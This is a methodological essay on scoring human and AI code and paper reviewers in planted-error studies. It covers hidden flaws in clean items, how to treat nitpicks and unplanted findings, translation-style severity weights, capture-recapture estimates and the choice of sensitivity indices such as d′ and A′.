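Published papers are generally poor clean items because many contain errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 papers from leading AI venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of them and an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, most of them minor. Those 316 flags came from papers in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake, so the confirmed share may be different in other papers. But it would have to be far lower for most of the 2,500 papers to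 be free of errors.

Hidden flaws lower good raters' scores the most. Suppose 10 of the 100 clean programs contain real bugs, and Raters A and B catch them as often as they catch planted ones. A's apparent false-alarm rate rises from 40 to 44 percent, and B's from 10 to 15 percent. As a result, d′ falls from 1.09 to 0.99 for A and from 1.53 to 1.29 for B. B's score falls further because a larger share of B's objections were correct. Matched pairs help a little, since a hidden bug is present in both versions and doesn't favour either, but the measured false-alarm rate is still too high.

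Vetting the clean items before the study is the obvious remedy, but it can fail. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, GPT-4o rejected 87.9 percent of the supposedly correct programs from one benchmark when it had to explain its verdict and propose a fix. Farrag later found that the benchmark's released test code defined its checks but never ran them. He audited the programs with stronger tests, then found defects in 79 that had passed the audit. His own reviewer models rejected 20.3 percent of "correct" programs under the original labels and 5.9 percent under the corrected ones. At their hit rate of 99.2 percent, that correction alone would raise d′ from 3.24 to 3.97.

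Those last defects came to light because Farrag looked for counterexamples to the programs that the reviewers had rejected. This is an efficient way to find wrongly labelled programs, but it only corrects errors in one direction. If a program has a hidden defect and every reviewer approves it, nobody looks at it again, and the approvals count as correct rejections when they are really misses. Checking a random sample of the approved programs as well would show how often this happens. (Whether a rater should also get credit for finding an unplanted flaw is a question for a later section.)

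Adjudicators will still be unable to settle some complaints, and how a study counts these can change its result. In the test of *sciwrite-lint* on real papers, the judge rated 14 percent of the findings true, 60 percent false and 26 percent uncertain. The false share is 60 percent if the uncertain findings stay in the total, 81 percent if they are left out and 86 percent if they count as false. Zubeldia and colleagues keep ambiguous complaints in the total but don't count them as false, which gives the lowest of the three rates. They also report the number of ambiguous complaints separately, so readers can recalculate the rate under another rule.

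## Separating invented problems from nitpicks

A complaint can be true but not worth making. Suppose a critic misses the bug in the discount program but makes three other complaints. The first, that the program crashes on an empty list of orders, is false. The second, that the 50 should be a named constant, is true but trivial. The third, that the program can't handle orders in euros, is true but irrelevant, because the company sells only in dollars.

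These complaints are an invented problem, a nitpick and an off-task complaint. A critic might also find a serious bug that nobody planted, which the next section covers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, models gave all three kinds of complaint as reasons for rejecting correct programs. Some claimed runtime errors without evidence, some objected to slow or untidy code, and some applied requirements that the task never stated. The wording of a complaint can change its category. For example, "the program lacks euro support" is off-task, but it becomes an invented problem if the critic falsely claims that the specification requires euro support.

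Some comments make no claim. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) classified 269 ChatGPT comments that matched nothing a human reviewer had said, judging 115 meaningful, 68 not meaningful and 86 generic. Most of the generic comments asked the developer to double-check the change or consider whether it needed others. Since such comments are neither true nor false, studies should probably count them separately.

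### Why a nitpick fits none of the four outcomes

Signal detection theory assumes that every item is either flawed or sound, but *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that many real signals don't divide so cleanly. The complaint that the 50 should be a named constant doesn't fit well into any of the theory's four categories. It isn't a hit, because it doesn't describe the planted bug, and it isn't quite a false alarm, because the 50 is in fact typed directly into the code. Nor is it a miss or a correct rejection, because in both cases the rater makes no objection.

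Nitpicks can still do harm. If a rater rejects a correct program because of an untidy variable name, the verdict is a false alarm even though the complaint is true. A study therefore needs to score verdicts and complaints separately. Suppose a critic with a hit rate of 0.80 complains about 50 of 100 clean programs, and 30 of those 50 receive only nitpicks. The critic's d′ is 0.84 if every complaint counts as an objection and 1.68 if nitpicks don't.

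Raters can also make the opposite mistake and treat a serious bug as a minor one. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, the model Haiku at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. Haiku may have treated those defects as minor, but the study didn't investigate why it accepted the patches.

### The CriticGPT questions

McAleese and colleagues compare two imaginary critiques of a buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes two minor quibbles and no errors. A single quality score would hide this difference, so contractors answered separate questions about each critique, including "Does the critique have ≥ 1 NITPICK?" and "Does the critique have ≥ 1 FAKE PROBLEM?" Answers again ran from 1 (no) to 7 (yes).

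The scale records how sure the contractor is that the critique contains a nitpick, so a critique with one obvious nitpick and a critique with ten would both score 7. The measure also becomes less informative as critiques get longer. If each claim has an independent 20 percent chance of being a nitpick, 59 percent of four-claim critiques and 89 percent of ten-claim critiques will contain at least one.

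The published chart shows the share of critiques with an invented problem, and the share with an invented problem, a nitpick or both. Subtracting the first share from the second gives the share with nitpicks but no invented problems. It doesn't give the total share with nitpicks, because some critiques have both.

One sample critique suggests why contractors agreed less about nitpicks and invented problems than about the planted bug. A program opened a file only for reading, and CriticGPT objected that this ignored possible needs to write to the file and could create vulnerabilities. CriticGPT described the code correctly, but its security warning seems unfounded. One contractor might call this a nitpick with an exaggerated consequence, and another might call it a fake problem.

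Judging whether a complaint is off-task is also hard. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, most false alarms concerned behaviour that the official fix shared, so even a perfect patch would have drawn the same objection. But coders initially agreed poorly on whether complaints went beyond the task's objective (kappa 0.20, 95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.42).

Nitpicks are hard to classify partly because whether a criticism is trivial depends on the purpose of the review. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) separate functional changes, which alter what a program does, from evolutionary ones, which make it easier to maintain. A complaint about naming is a nitpick if the company only needs the program to calculate prices correctly, but it may be worth making if someone has to maintain the program for ten years. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for which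 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers, one expert described a criticism as true "but unlikely to change any major conclusion", which is not the test a copy editor would use.

### Four scoring rules

Suppose two critics review the discount program, and both catch the planted bug. Critic X also makes three nitpicks and falsely claims that the program crashes on an empty list. Critic Y makes no nitpicks but falsely claims that the program crashes on an empty list and that a code comment contains a spelling mistake.

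A simple score is the share of complaints that are catches. If C is the number of catches, I the number of invented problems and N the number of nitpicks, a general version is

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{C}{C + I + wN},$$

where w is the weight of a nitpick compared with an invented problem. Setting w to 1 treats nitpicks as false alarms, setting it to 0 ignores them, and a value in between gives a fractional penalty. The alternative is a severity threshold. For example, the researchers could decide in advance to count a complaint only if the fault it describes, supposing it existed, would crash the program or produce a wrong price.

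| Rule | Critic X | Critic Y | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitpicks are false alarms (w = 1) | 1/5 = 20% | 1/3 = 33% | Y |
| Fractional penalty (w = 0.2) | 1/2.6 = 38% | 1/3 = 33% | X |
| Nitpicks ignored (w = 0) | 1/2 = 50% | 1/3 = 33% | X |
| Severity threshold | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% | Tie |

The ranking of X and Y reverses at w = 1/3, so a researcher who chose the weight after seeing the critiques could decide which one ranks higher. The threshold produces a tie because it removes Y's false claim about spelling as well as X's nitpicks. On the CriticGPT form, Y would score better on nitpicks and the two would tie on invented problems, although Y invented twice as many.

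Treating nitpicks as false alarms makes a critic with three fussy but accurate remarks look as unreliable as one that invented three crashes. Ignoring nitpicks would give a perfect score to a critic that caught one error and made thirty nitpicks. Counting each nitpick as a fraction of a false alarm avoids both problems, but researchers have to justify the fraction. It should depend on how much of the reader's time a nitpick takes and how much it reduces their trust, which a later section discusses.

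A threshold is probably best when the study is about verdicts, because the researchers can give raters the same threshold. If they tell raters to reject a program only for a wrong price or a crash, a rejection over a variable name is clearly a false alarm. The threshold should also apply to the answer key. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) examined an expert-made key of real issues and found six that none of 20 review tools had caught. Four were minor style concerns that experienced reviewers would usually skip, so the tools lost credit for not nitpicking.

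If critics labelled their own nitpicks, they could avoid penalties by marking doubtful claims as nitpicks. The review tool CodeRabbit already labels its comments with headers such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" and "Nitpick", but *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) does not treat these headers as a severity scale.

### Severity weights from translation

Researchers who evaluate translations have long faced a similar problem. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, annotators mark each error and rate its severity. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines major errors as those that change the meaning, can mislead, or substantially harm understanding, and minor errors as those that largely preserve the meaning and mostly affect style.

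Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark up to five errors per segment and added up these weights:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Text too garbled to count as a translation | 25 |
| Other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Purely subjective objection | 0 |

The MQM standard recommends a weight of 10 for major errors. Freitag and colleagues kept the weight of minor errors at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and resampled the data to check how stable the ranking of translation systems was. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

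Minor errors alone would have given a misleading ranking. In the Chinese-to-English test, one of the two human translations came last of ten on minor errors but second on major errors and second overall. The minor-error scores ranged only from 0.74 to 0.82 per segment, while the major-error scores ranged from 2.71 to 5.08.

The w of 0.2 in the example comes from the ratio of 1 to 5. That ratio is a reasonable starting point, but Freitag and colleagues chose it to rank translations, and a nitpick in a critique does a different kind of harm from a clumsy phrase in a translation. A study that borrows the ratio should also report the raw counts of catches, nitpicks and invented problems, so readers can try other weights.

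Fractional weights can even enter d′. Parasuraman and colleagues give each item a value s between 0 and 1 for how much of a signal it is, and each response a value r for how strongly the rater objected. Every item is then partly a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection:

$$\text{hit} = \min(s, r), \qquad \text{miss} = \max(s - r, 0),$$

$$\text{false alarm} = \max(r - s, 0), \qquad \text{correct rejection} = \min(1 - s, 1 - r).$$

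The fuzzy hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of s, and the fuzzy false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of 1 − s. Suppose the 100 buggy programs have an s of 1, 50 of the clean programs have a trivial blemish and an s of 0.2, and the other 50 are spotless and have an s of 0. Rater A flags 80 buggy programs and 40 clean ones. The ordinary d′ is 1.09 whichever clean programs Rater A flags, but the fuzzy d′ is 1.21 if all 40 have a blemish and 0.74 if all 40 are spotless.

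This seems fairer to a rater who objects only to programs with some flaw. But approving a blemished program also counts as a fifth of a miss, which is wrong if the company doesn't want to hear about blemishes. A later test (Szalma and Hancock, 2013, *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*) supports using the ordinary formulas with fuzzy rates. It also found that the fuzzy version gives higher sensitivity when an event's category is ambiguous, so fuzzy and ordinary values of d′ aren't comparable.

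### When nitpicks count as successes

Nitpicks raise scores on some measures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI review systems on 174 code changes from open-source projects, each with a real defect that developers later fixed. A judge model labelled every comment as a hit on the known defect, a valid suggestion or noise. The known-defect detection rate is the share of changes in which at least one comment identifies the defect. The usefulness rate is the share of comments that are hits or valid suggestions.

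| System | Known defects detected | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with self-review | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, with self-review | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, with self-review | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

Gemini Code Assist ranked third of the nine systems on usefulness but eighth on detection. Under the main judging prompt, style comments counted as valid, and the noise label was only for comments the judge found really annoying or unhelpful. By this rule, a critic with one catch and one invented problem has a usefulness rate of 50 percent, and adding eight accurate nitpicks can raise it to 90 percent. Valid suggestions can also include serious bugs missing from the answer key, so a high usefulness rate with few detections doesn't prove that a tool mostly nitpicks.

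The usefulness rate also depends heavily on the judge. Pereira and colleagues had three judge models score the same set of GPT-5.2 comments with three prompts. The detection rate ranged from 21.8 to 31.0 percent, but the usefulness rate ranged from 15.4 to 99.1 percent. The lowest usefulness rate came from the prompt meant to be lenient, which named the three labels without defining them. Three expert developers also disagreed when they labelled 60 comments, with each pair agreeing on between 48 and 75 percent of them.

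### Whether developers act on a comment

In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues track AI review comments on public code changes, more than 500,000 so far. They count a suggestion as useful if the developer then addresses the same concern, instead of asking a judge what is useful. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work at companies whose tools it ranks.

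One objection is that developers ignore good advice and follow trivial advice. A developer may agree with a comment but postpone the fix, or fix the problem in a later change that the benchmark doesn't connect to the comment. More than half of the code changes showed no human activity after the AI's review, so the researchers exclude such changes from the scores. A comment can also get credit without having influenced the developer, because the judge checks whether the developer fixed the same problem, but not why.

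To test the measure, experts assessed 150 comments from 11 tools without seeing how the developers had responded. They rated 36 accurate, 80 partly accurate and 34 inaccurate. For 55 of the partly accurate comments, the expert's only reservation was that a later commit had fixed the problem. Adding those 55 to the 36 accurate comments, 91 of the 150 (60.7 percent) described a real issue at the time of the review. Across the 11 tools, the share of comments that described a real issue had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the share of suggestions that developers acted on.

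This is decent evidence that developers' actions can help rank tools by accuracy, although some tools contributed only six or seven comments to the test. It is weaker evidence about individual comments, and almost no evidence about nitpicks, because a nitpick can describe a real issue. In the benchmark, developers acted on between 60 and 63 percent of suggestions at every severity level, from low to critical, which suggests that their actions don't identify nitpicks well. Renaming a constant takes a minute, so a developer may do it without thinking that the comment was worth making.

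Asking experts whether a comment is actionable doesn't solve the problem either. They rated 148 of the 150 comments actionable, including at least 57 about issues that their ratings didn't confirm as real.

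## Scoring genuine flaws that nobody planted

Suppose a critic misses the planted bug in the discount program but notices that customers who edit an order get the discount twice. The engineers confirm the problem. They overlooked it when they tested the program, so it isn't in the answer key, and a study that only compares complaints with the key will score the critic's claim as false.

As with hidden bugs in clean programs, good raters lose the most from this, because more of their unmatched claims are correct.

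### Four ways to treat unmatched claims

Suppose a critic makes 100 claims, and 30 of them match planted errors. Song uses the easiest rule to apply, which counts the other 70 as false and gives a precision of 30 percent. If the matches are right, this figure is a lower bound, since any real flaw among the 70 would raise it.

Researchers can instead drop the unmatched claims. But then precision is 30 out of 30, and any other critic with at least one match would also score 100 percent. This effectively leaves recall as the only measure, so a critic is not penalized for inventing problems.

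A third option is to have experts judge all 70. This is as accurate as the experts are, but it is slow. Experts spending ten minutes on each of the 3,641 comments in Litvak's peer-review benchmark would need about 600 hours.

Judging a random sample is usually the best compromise. Say the experts draw 20 of the 70 unmatched claims and find that 8 describe real flaws. If 40 percent of all the unmatched claims are real, that makes 28, and adding the 30 matched claims gives a precision of 58 percent. In general, with M matched claims, U unmatched claims and a share s of the sample judged real,

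$$\text{precision} = \frac{M + sU}{M + U}.$$

With a sample of 20, the 95 percent interval for s runs from 22 to 61 percent (using Wilson's method, which works well for small samples), so precision could be anywhere from 45 to 73 percent. That rules out a precision of 30 percent, but it doesn't distinguish this critic from one with a precision of 50 or 65 percent. Each critic also needs its own sample, because s can differ greatly between critics.

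### The GUITAR-Bench audit

In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 defects in 20 web apps and had AI agents look for them by using the apps. With one defect, clicking a contact in the inbox opens a chat with the next person on the list. Ten of the apps are open-source projects, and ten are AI-written imitations of commercial products such as Gmail. The agents saw only screenshots, and nobody told them what to test.

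The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5.5, found 69 of the 95 defects (72.6 percent), but only 31.2 percent of its 237 reports matched one. To check the unmatched reports, the researchers took 20 from each of five agents, replayed the agent's actions on the clean and altered apps, and inspected the source code. They call the share that described real defects the out-of-list discovery rate. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their figures, with a 95 percent interval for the sampling error.

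| Agent | Reports matching a planted defect | Unmatched reports found real | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 31.2% | 11 of 20 | 69.0% (55–82) |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.5% | 8 of 20 | 47.5% (32–66) |
| Simple setup, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.0% | 1 of 20 | 14.5% (11–31) |
| Simple setup, Qwen3.7-Plus | 7.3% | 2 of 20 | 16.6% (10–35) |
| Simple setup, GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.6% | 4 of 20 | 24.5% (13–45) |

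The strongest agent gains the most from the correction, 38 points. The correction also reverses the ranking of the three agents in the simple setup (a basic control program that the researchers wrote), but their intervals overlap too much for either ranking to be reliable.

The intervals are also too narrow, because each sample took ten reports from the open-source apps and ten from the imitations, regardless of how the agent's unmatched reports were split between the two. For Claude Code with Opus 5.5, 3 of the 10 reports on open-source apps were real, compared with 8 of the 10 on imitations. Depending on the split, its corrected precision could be anywhere from 52 to 86 percent, even before accounting for sampling error. A study that samples this way should weight each group's results by its number of unmatched reports.

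Wang and colleagues argue that recall should come first for now, because most agents still miss most of the planted defects, and that precision should matter more later. That seems reasonable for tracking research progress. But a developer who has to read 237 reports would want to know now whether one third or two thirds of them are real.

### Confirmed, plausible and fabricated

Another approach is to divide unmatched claims into more than one category. In SWE-PRBench, where the answer key consists of human reviewers' comments rather than planted errors, Kumar has a judge model sort AI comments into three groups. A confirmed comment raises the same issue as a human comment. A plausible comment is factually correct and reasonable, but no human made it. A fabricated comment describes a bug that doesn't exist, gets a fact wrong or refers to code that the AI reviewer never saw.

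The scoring formula subtracts points for fabricated comments. It doesn't count plausible comments as hallucinations, but it applies a small penalty when they make up more than 70 percent of a review. This discourages reviewers from padding one confirmed issue with dozens of unobjectionable remarks.

The label "plausible" covers both a serious bug that every human missed and a nitpick that nobody thought worth mentioning. It is also partly a default, because it includes any comment that matches nothing and that the judge doesn't call fabricated. If the judge tends to accept false comments that sound reasonable, the eight models' average fabrication rates, which range from 19 percent for GPT-4o to 42 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, may be too low.

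### Who decides, and how they go wrong

A judge who accepts false claims that sound real helps bad critics most. Suppose two critics each make 30 claims that match planted flaws and 70 that don't. Of the unmatched claims, 28 of the first critic's are real and none of the second's are. If the judge accepts every real claim and a fifth of the false ones, the first critic's precision comes out at 66 percent instead of 58, and the second's at 44 percent instead of 30.

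Researchers can measure this by slipping claims they know to be false in among those the judge assesses, much as Farrag did with rewritten explanations. If they add some claims they know to be real, they can also apply the earlier correction for matcher errors.

Ideally, the judge can test a claim instead of relying on how it sounds. Wang and colleagues could replay the agent's actions and see whether the app malfunctioned. Many claims about scientific papers can't be tested this way, and the judge models in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues agreed only moderately about them.

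People who know the work well may not be the best judges of claimed flaws in it. The engineers who declared the 100 programs clean would be admitting an oversight each time they accepted a claim, and a paper's authors have even more at stake. Judges should at least not know which critic made a claim, or whether that critic is a person or a model.

### Pooling what the raters find

When several raters review the same item, researchers can merge their real findings into a larger answer key. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) did this for human and AI reviews of 600 machine-learning papers. A model extracted every flaw that any review mentioned, checked each one against the paper, merged descriptions of the same problem and labelled the valid flaws critical or minor. Each reviewer's recall is the share of these valid flaws that the reviewer found.

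A flaw stays in the pool even if only one reviewer raised it, and the checking model isn't told how many did. Requiring two reviewers to agree would throw out flaws that only one unusually good reviewer noticed, and it would keep errors that several models make in the same way.

Pooled recall is still too high, because the pool leaves out every flaw that all the reviewers missed. GUITAR-Bench shows how large the effect can be, since the number of planted defects is known. In the simple setup, Opus 5.5 found 40 of the 95, or 42 percent. The six models tested in that setup found 53 between them, so against their pool Opus would have a recall of 75 percent. Adding Claude Code's findings enlarges the pool to 77 and lowers that figure to 52 percent, although Opus's 40 finds are unchanged. Pooled recall can therefore rank raters within one study, but it isn't comparable between studies with different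 raters.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate what the pool is missing. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. In a review, the flaws that one reviewer finds are the marked animals, and the second reviewer's findings are the second catch. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

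$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 real flaws in a long program and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 20, or 60 percent. If the first reviewer also found 60 percent of all the flaws, there must be 50 in total. Together the reviewers found 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain.

The capture-recapture estimate works only if the second reviewer is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first reviewer found it. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), the estimate is too low when reviewers collaborate, because they find more flaws in common, and too high when they specialize in different kinds of flaw, because they find fewer.

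Even reviewers who work separately will find too many of the same flaws if some flaws are easier to find than others. If each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of catching each of 10 easy flaws and a 10 percent chance of catching each of 10 hard ones, each finds about 10 flaws. About 8 of those are the same, so the formula gives a total of about 12 instead of 20.

AI reviewers seem to share many blind spots. The true total is known for planted errors, so the formula can be checked against it. The figures from Song and GUITAR-Bench allow four such checks. The last two rows use averages over pairs of runs.

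| Reviewers | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song: the model that produced the material, and GPT-5.4 | 56 | 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 |
| GUITAR-Bench: Claude Code, and six simple-setup models pooled | 69 | 53 | 45 | 81 | 95 |
| GUITAR-Bench: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, run twice | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.2 | 33 | 95 |
| GUITAR-Bench: GLM-5.3-Flash, run twice | 23.5 | 23.5 | 13.8 | 40 | 95 |

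All four estimates are too low. In Song's study, the two reviewers left 65 errors unfound, but the formula predicts only 17. Running one model twice is the worst choice. Two DeepSeek runs give an estimate of 33, which is lower than the 34 defects the same model found over four runs.

Human reviewers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Briand and colleagues tested methods of estimating the number of defects, using reviews of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The documents had 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no method was satisfactory with fewer than four reviewers. With three, even the best method, the jackknife, underestimated by a median of 27 percent. The jackknife allows for some flaws being harder to find than others, and most of the evaluations covered in *Capture-recapture in software inspections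 after 10 years research* recommend it.

Invented problems, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each reviewer in the 50-flaw example also invents 10 problems, and no two are alike, the formula gives 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which concerns references inside a computer-checked proof, likens such false entries to the "ghost individuals" that ecologists create when they misidentify an animal. The estimate also rises when researchers fail to notice that two reviewers have described the same flaw. If they recognize only 8 of the 12 shared flaws in the original example, it rises from 50 to 75.

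Someone has to check the claims and merge the duplicates before using the formula. The result is then best read as a rough minimum, at least for AI reviewers that all look for the same kinds of flaw.

### Reporting planted and unplanted hits separately

Planted errors can also serve as the marked animals in a capture-recapture estimate, an idea Briand and colleagues credit to Mills in 1972. Suppose a tester finds 60 of 100 planted errors and 9 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the 9 should be 60 percent of the real errors, which makes 15 in total and leaves 6 to find. But critics argued that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If the tester catches only 30 percent of the real errors, there are 30 in total and 21 remain.

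The same doubt is a good reason not to merge the two kinds of hit. The hit rate for planted errors has a known denominator, but nobody knows how many unplanted flaws there were. Adding the tester's 9 real errors to the answer key would give 69 hits out of 109, or 63 percent, which is not the hit rate for either kind. It would also favour this tester over others, because this tester found every flaw added to the key. A study can avoid both problems by reporting the hit rate for planted errors and a separate count of confirmed unplanted flaws.

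Verdicts on whole programs need a different fix. If the judges confirm that a supposedly clean program has a real bug, the researchers should remove it from the clean set for every rater, including those who approved it. Suppose 4 of Rater B's 10 false alarms are correct objections, and Rater A flagged 3 of the same 4 programs. Removing those programs leaves 96 clean ones, with 6 false alarms for B and 37 for A. B's d′ rises from 1.53 to 1.79, while A's rises only from 1.09 to 1.13.

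## Choosing a sensitivity index: d-prime, A-prime, AUC and F1

Once researchers have matched the complaints and corrected the answer key, they have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each rater. To rank the raters, they usually combine the two rates into a single index, and the ranking can depend on which index they choose. For example, Rater A catches 80 percent of the flawed programs and wrongly flags 40 percent of the clean ones, while Rater B catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent.

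| Index | Rater A | Rater B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.53 | B |
| A′ | 0.79 | 0.85 | B |
| AUC, if the suspicion curves are equally wide | 0.78 | 0.86 | B |
| F1, half of the programs flawed | 0.73 | 0.71 | A |
| F1, a tenth of the programs flawed | 0.30 | 0.48 | B |

Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, discuss the same problem in tests where people say whether they have seen a picture before. They argue that ranking two people means asking who would have more hits if both had the same false-alarm rate. Each rater's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. A study of yes/no verdicts measures only one point on each curve, and the rest comes from the index's assumptions.

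The assumptions can lead to very different predictions, at most one of which can be right. Suppose B became strict enough to flag only 2 percent of clean programs. B would then catch 30 percent of the bugs if d′ stayed the same, 45 percent if A′ did, and 52 percent if the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate did.

### d′

The formula, z(H) − z(F), needs only one pair of rates but assumes normal, equally wide suspicion curves.

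Equal width is doubtful in a planted-error study. Some bugs are obvious and others barely noticeable, so suspicion probably varies more among flawed programs than among clean ones. Brady and colleagues make a similar point about memory, since people don't learn every picture equally well. ROC curves also provide direct evidence. If both suspicion curves are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the width of the clean curve divided by the width of the flawed one, so equal widths would give a slope of 1. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, found that straight lines fitted data from psychology experiments and several diagnostic fields well, but their slopes varied.

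If the two curves have unequal widths, A and B could be equally good. For example, if the flawed curve were 1.75 times as wide as the clean one and their centres were 1.72 clean standard deviations apart, a threshold of 0.25 would give A's two rates and a threshold of 1.28 would give B's. But in recognition-memory experiments the ratio of widths is typically nearer 1.25, and at that ratio B would still be better, catching about 86 percent of the bugs at A's false-alarm rate. So a moderate difference in width doesn't change the ranking of A and B, though it might if their sensitivities were closer.

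The other difficulty is that z(0) and z(1) are infinite, so d′ has no finite value for a rater who catches every bug or never raises a false alarm. This happens often in small studies. Peh and colleagues expect it in their tests of people who correct AI drafts, because each draft contains only a few errors. They recommend the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of flawed items and the number of clean items:

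$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{flawed items} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{\text{clean items} + 1}.$$

Suppose a rater catches all 20 planted bugs and wrongly flags 2 of 20 clean programs. The corrected hit rate is 20.5/21, or 0.976, and the corrected false-alarm rate is 2.5/21, or 0.119. This gives a d′ of 3.16.

The correction applies to every rater, including those whose rates are not extreme. It pulls d′ towards zero, more strongly when there are fewer items.

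| Programs judged | Rater A | Rater B | A rater who makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed, 10 clean | 0.98 | 1.33 | 3.38 |
| 100 flawed, 100 clean | 1.08 | 1.51 | 5.16 |
| Uncorrected | 1.09 | 1.53 | Infinite |

The last column depends only on the number of programs. A critic with a d′ of 5.16 in a large study may therefore be no better than one with a d′ of 3.38 in a small study, since neither made a mistake. More items or harder bugs would separate them, but a different correction would not.

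Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, tested the log-linear rule on simulated raters with a known d′. He compared it with a common alternative that changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1, moving them by half a response. The average d′ under the log-linear rule was usually closer to the true value and always below it, while the average under the alternative could be too high or too low. For example, for strict raters with a true d′ of 3, experiments of 100 trials gave an average of 2.98 with the log-linear rule and 3.12 with the alternative.

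Both rules did badly with raters who objected to almost everything. When the true d′ was 1 and the false-alarm rate was 95 percent, the alternative gave an average d′ of only 0.56 over 100 trials. AI checkers can object this often, as did the model that rejected 96 percent of correct restaurant recommendations. A low d′ for such a checker in a small study is weak evidence that it can't tell good work from bad.

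### A′

A′ ("A-prime") uses the same two rates as d′. For a rater whose hit rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate, the formula is

$$A' = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(H - F)(1 + H - F)}{4H(1 - F)}.$$

A′ runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. For A, the fraction is (0.40 × 1.40)/(4 × 0.80 × 0.60), or 0.29, so A′ is 0.79. For B, the fraction is 0.35, so A′ is 0.85. Unlike d′, A′ stays finite when one of the rates is 0 or 1, as long as the rater catches at least one error and approves at least one correct item.

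Irwin Pollack and Donald Norman proposed A′ in 1964 as an estimate of the area under the ROC curve from a single point. Rater A could halve both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by ignoring a random half of all suspicions, or raise both by flagging some of the approved programs at random. These strategies trace two straight lines from A's point, one to the corner where the rater flags nothing and one to the corner where the rater flags everything. A real change of criterion should do at least as well as random guessing, so the curve shouldn't fall below these lines. The area under them is 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B. Extending the lines past A's point forms two triangles that may or may not lie under the curve, and A′ adds half of their combined area.

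Researchers called A′ nonparametric, meaning free of assumptions about distributions, because bell curves don't appear in its derivation. In *Triangles in ROC space*, Macmillan and Creelman (1996) found 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited A′ or a related index of bias. Of the 40 they sampled, 28 used the measures to analyse data, and 25 of those 28 gave the supposed freedom from assumptions as the reason.

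Macmillan and Creelman reject the label because A′ still implies a particular family of ROC curves. They show that the formula can be rewritten as

$$A' = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right),$$

where p is the average of H and 1 − F, and R is the odds ratio. A flags four flawed programs for every one approved, but only two clean programs for every three approved, so R is 4 ÷ (2/3), or 6. If the odds ratio stays constant as the criterion moves, the suspicion curves can be logistic, a bell shape much like the normal one. If p stays constant, they can be rectangular, with every level of suspicion in a range equally common.

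A′ combines the odds ratio and p. It behaves much like the odds ratio when sensitivity is low and like p when sensitivity is high, because 1/R is then almost zero. Anyone who uses A′ to compare raters with different criteria is therefore assuming roughly logistic ROC curves for poor raters and rectangular ones for good raters. Macmillan and Creelman note that real ROC data often support the logistic shape but not the rectangular one. They also point out that such measures carry assumptions even when their inventors are unaware of them.

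Swets argued that every analysis of hits and false alarms assumes a model. Brady and colleagues call the assumptions behind A′ largely untenable, citing Macmillan and Creelman and a 2003 critique by Pastore and colleagues.

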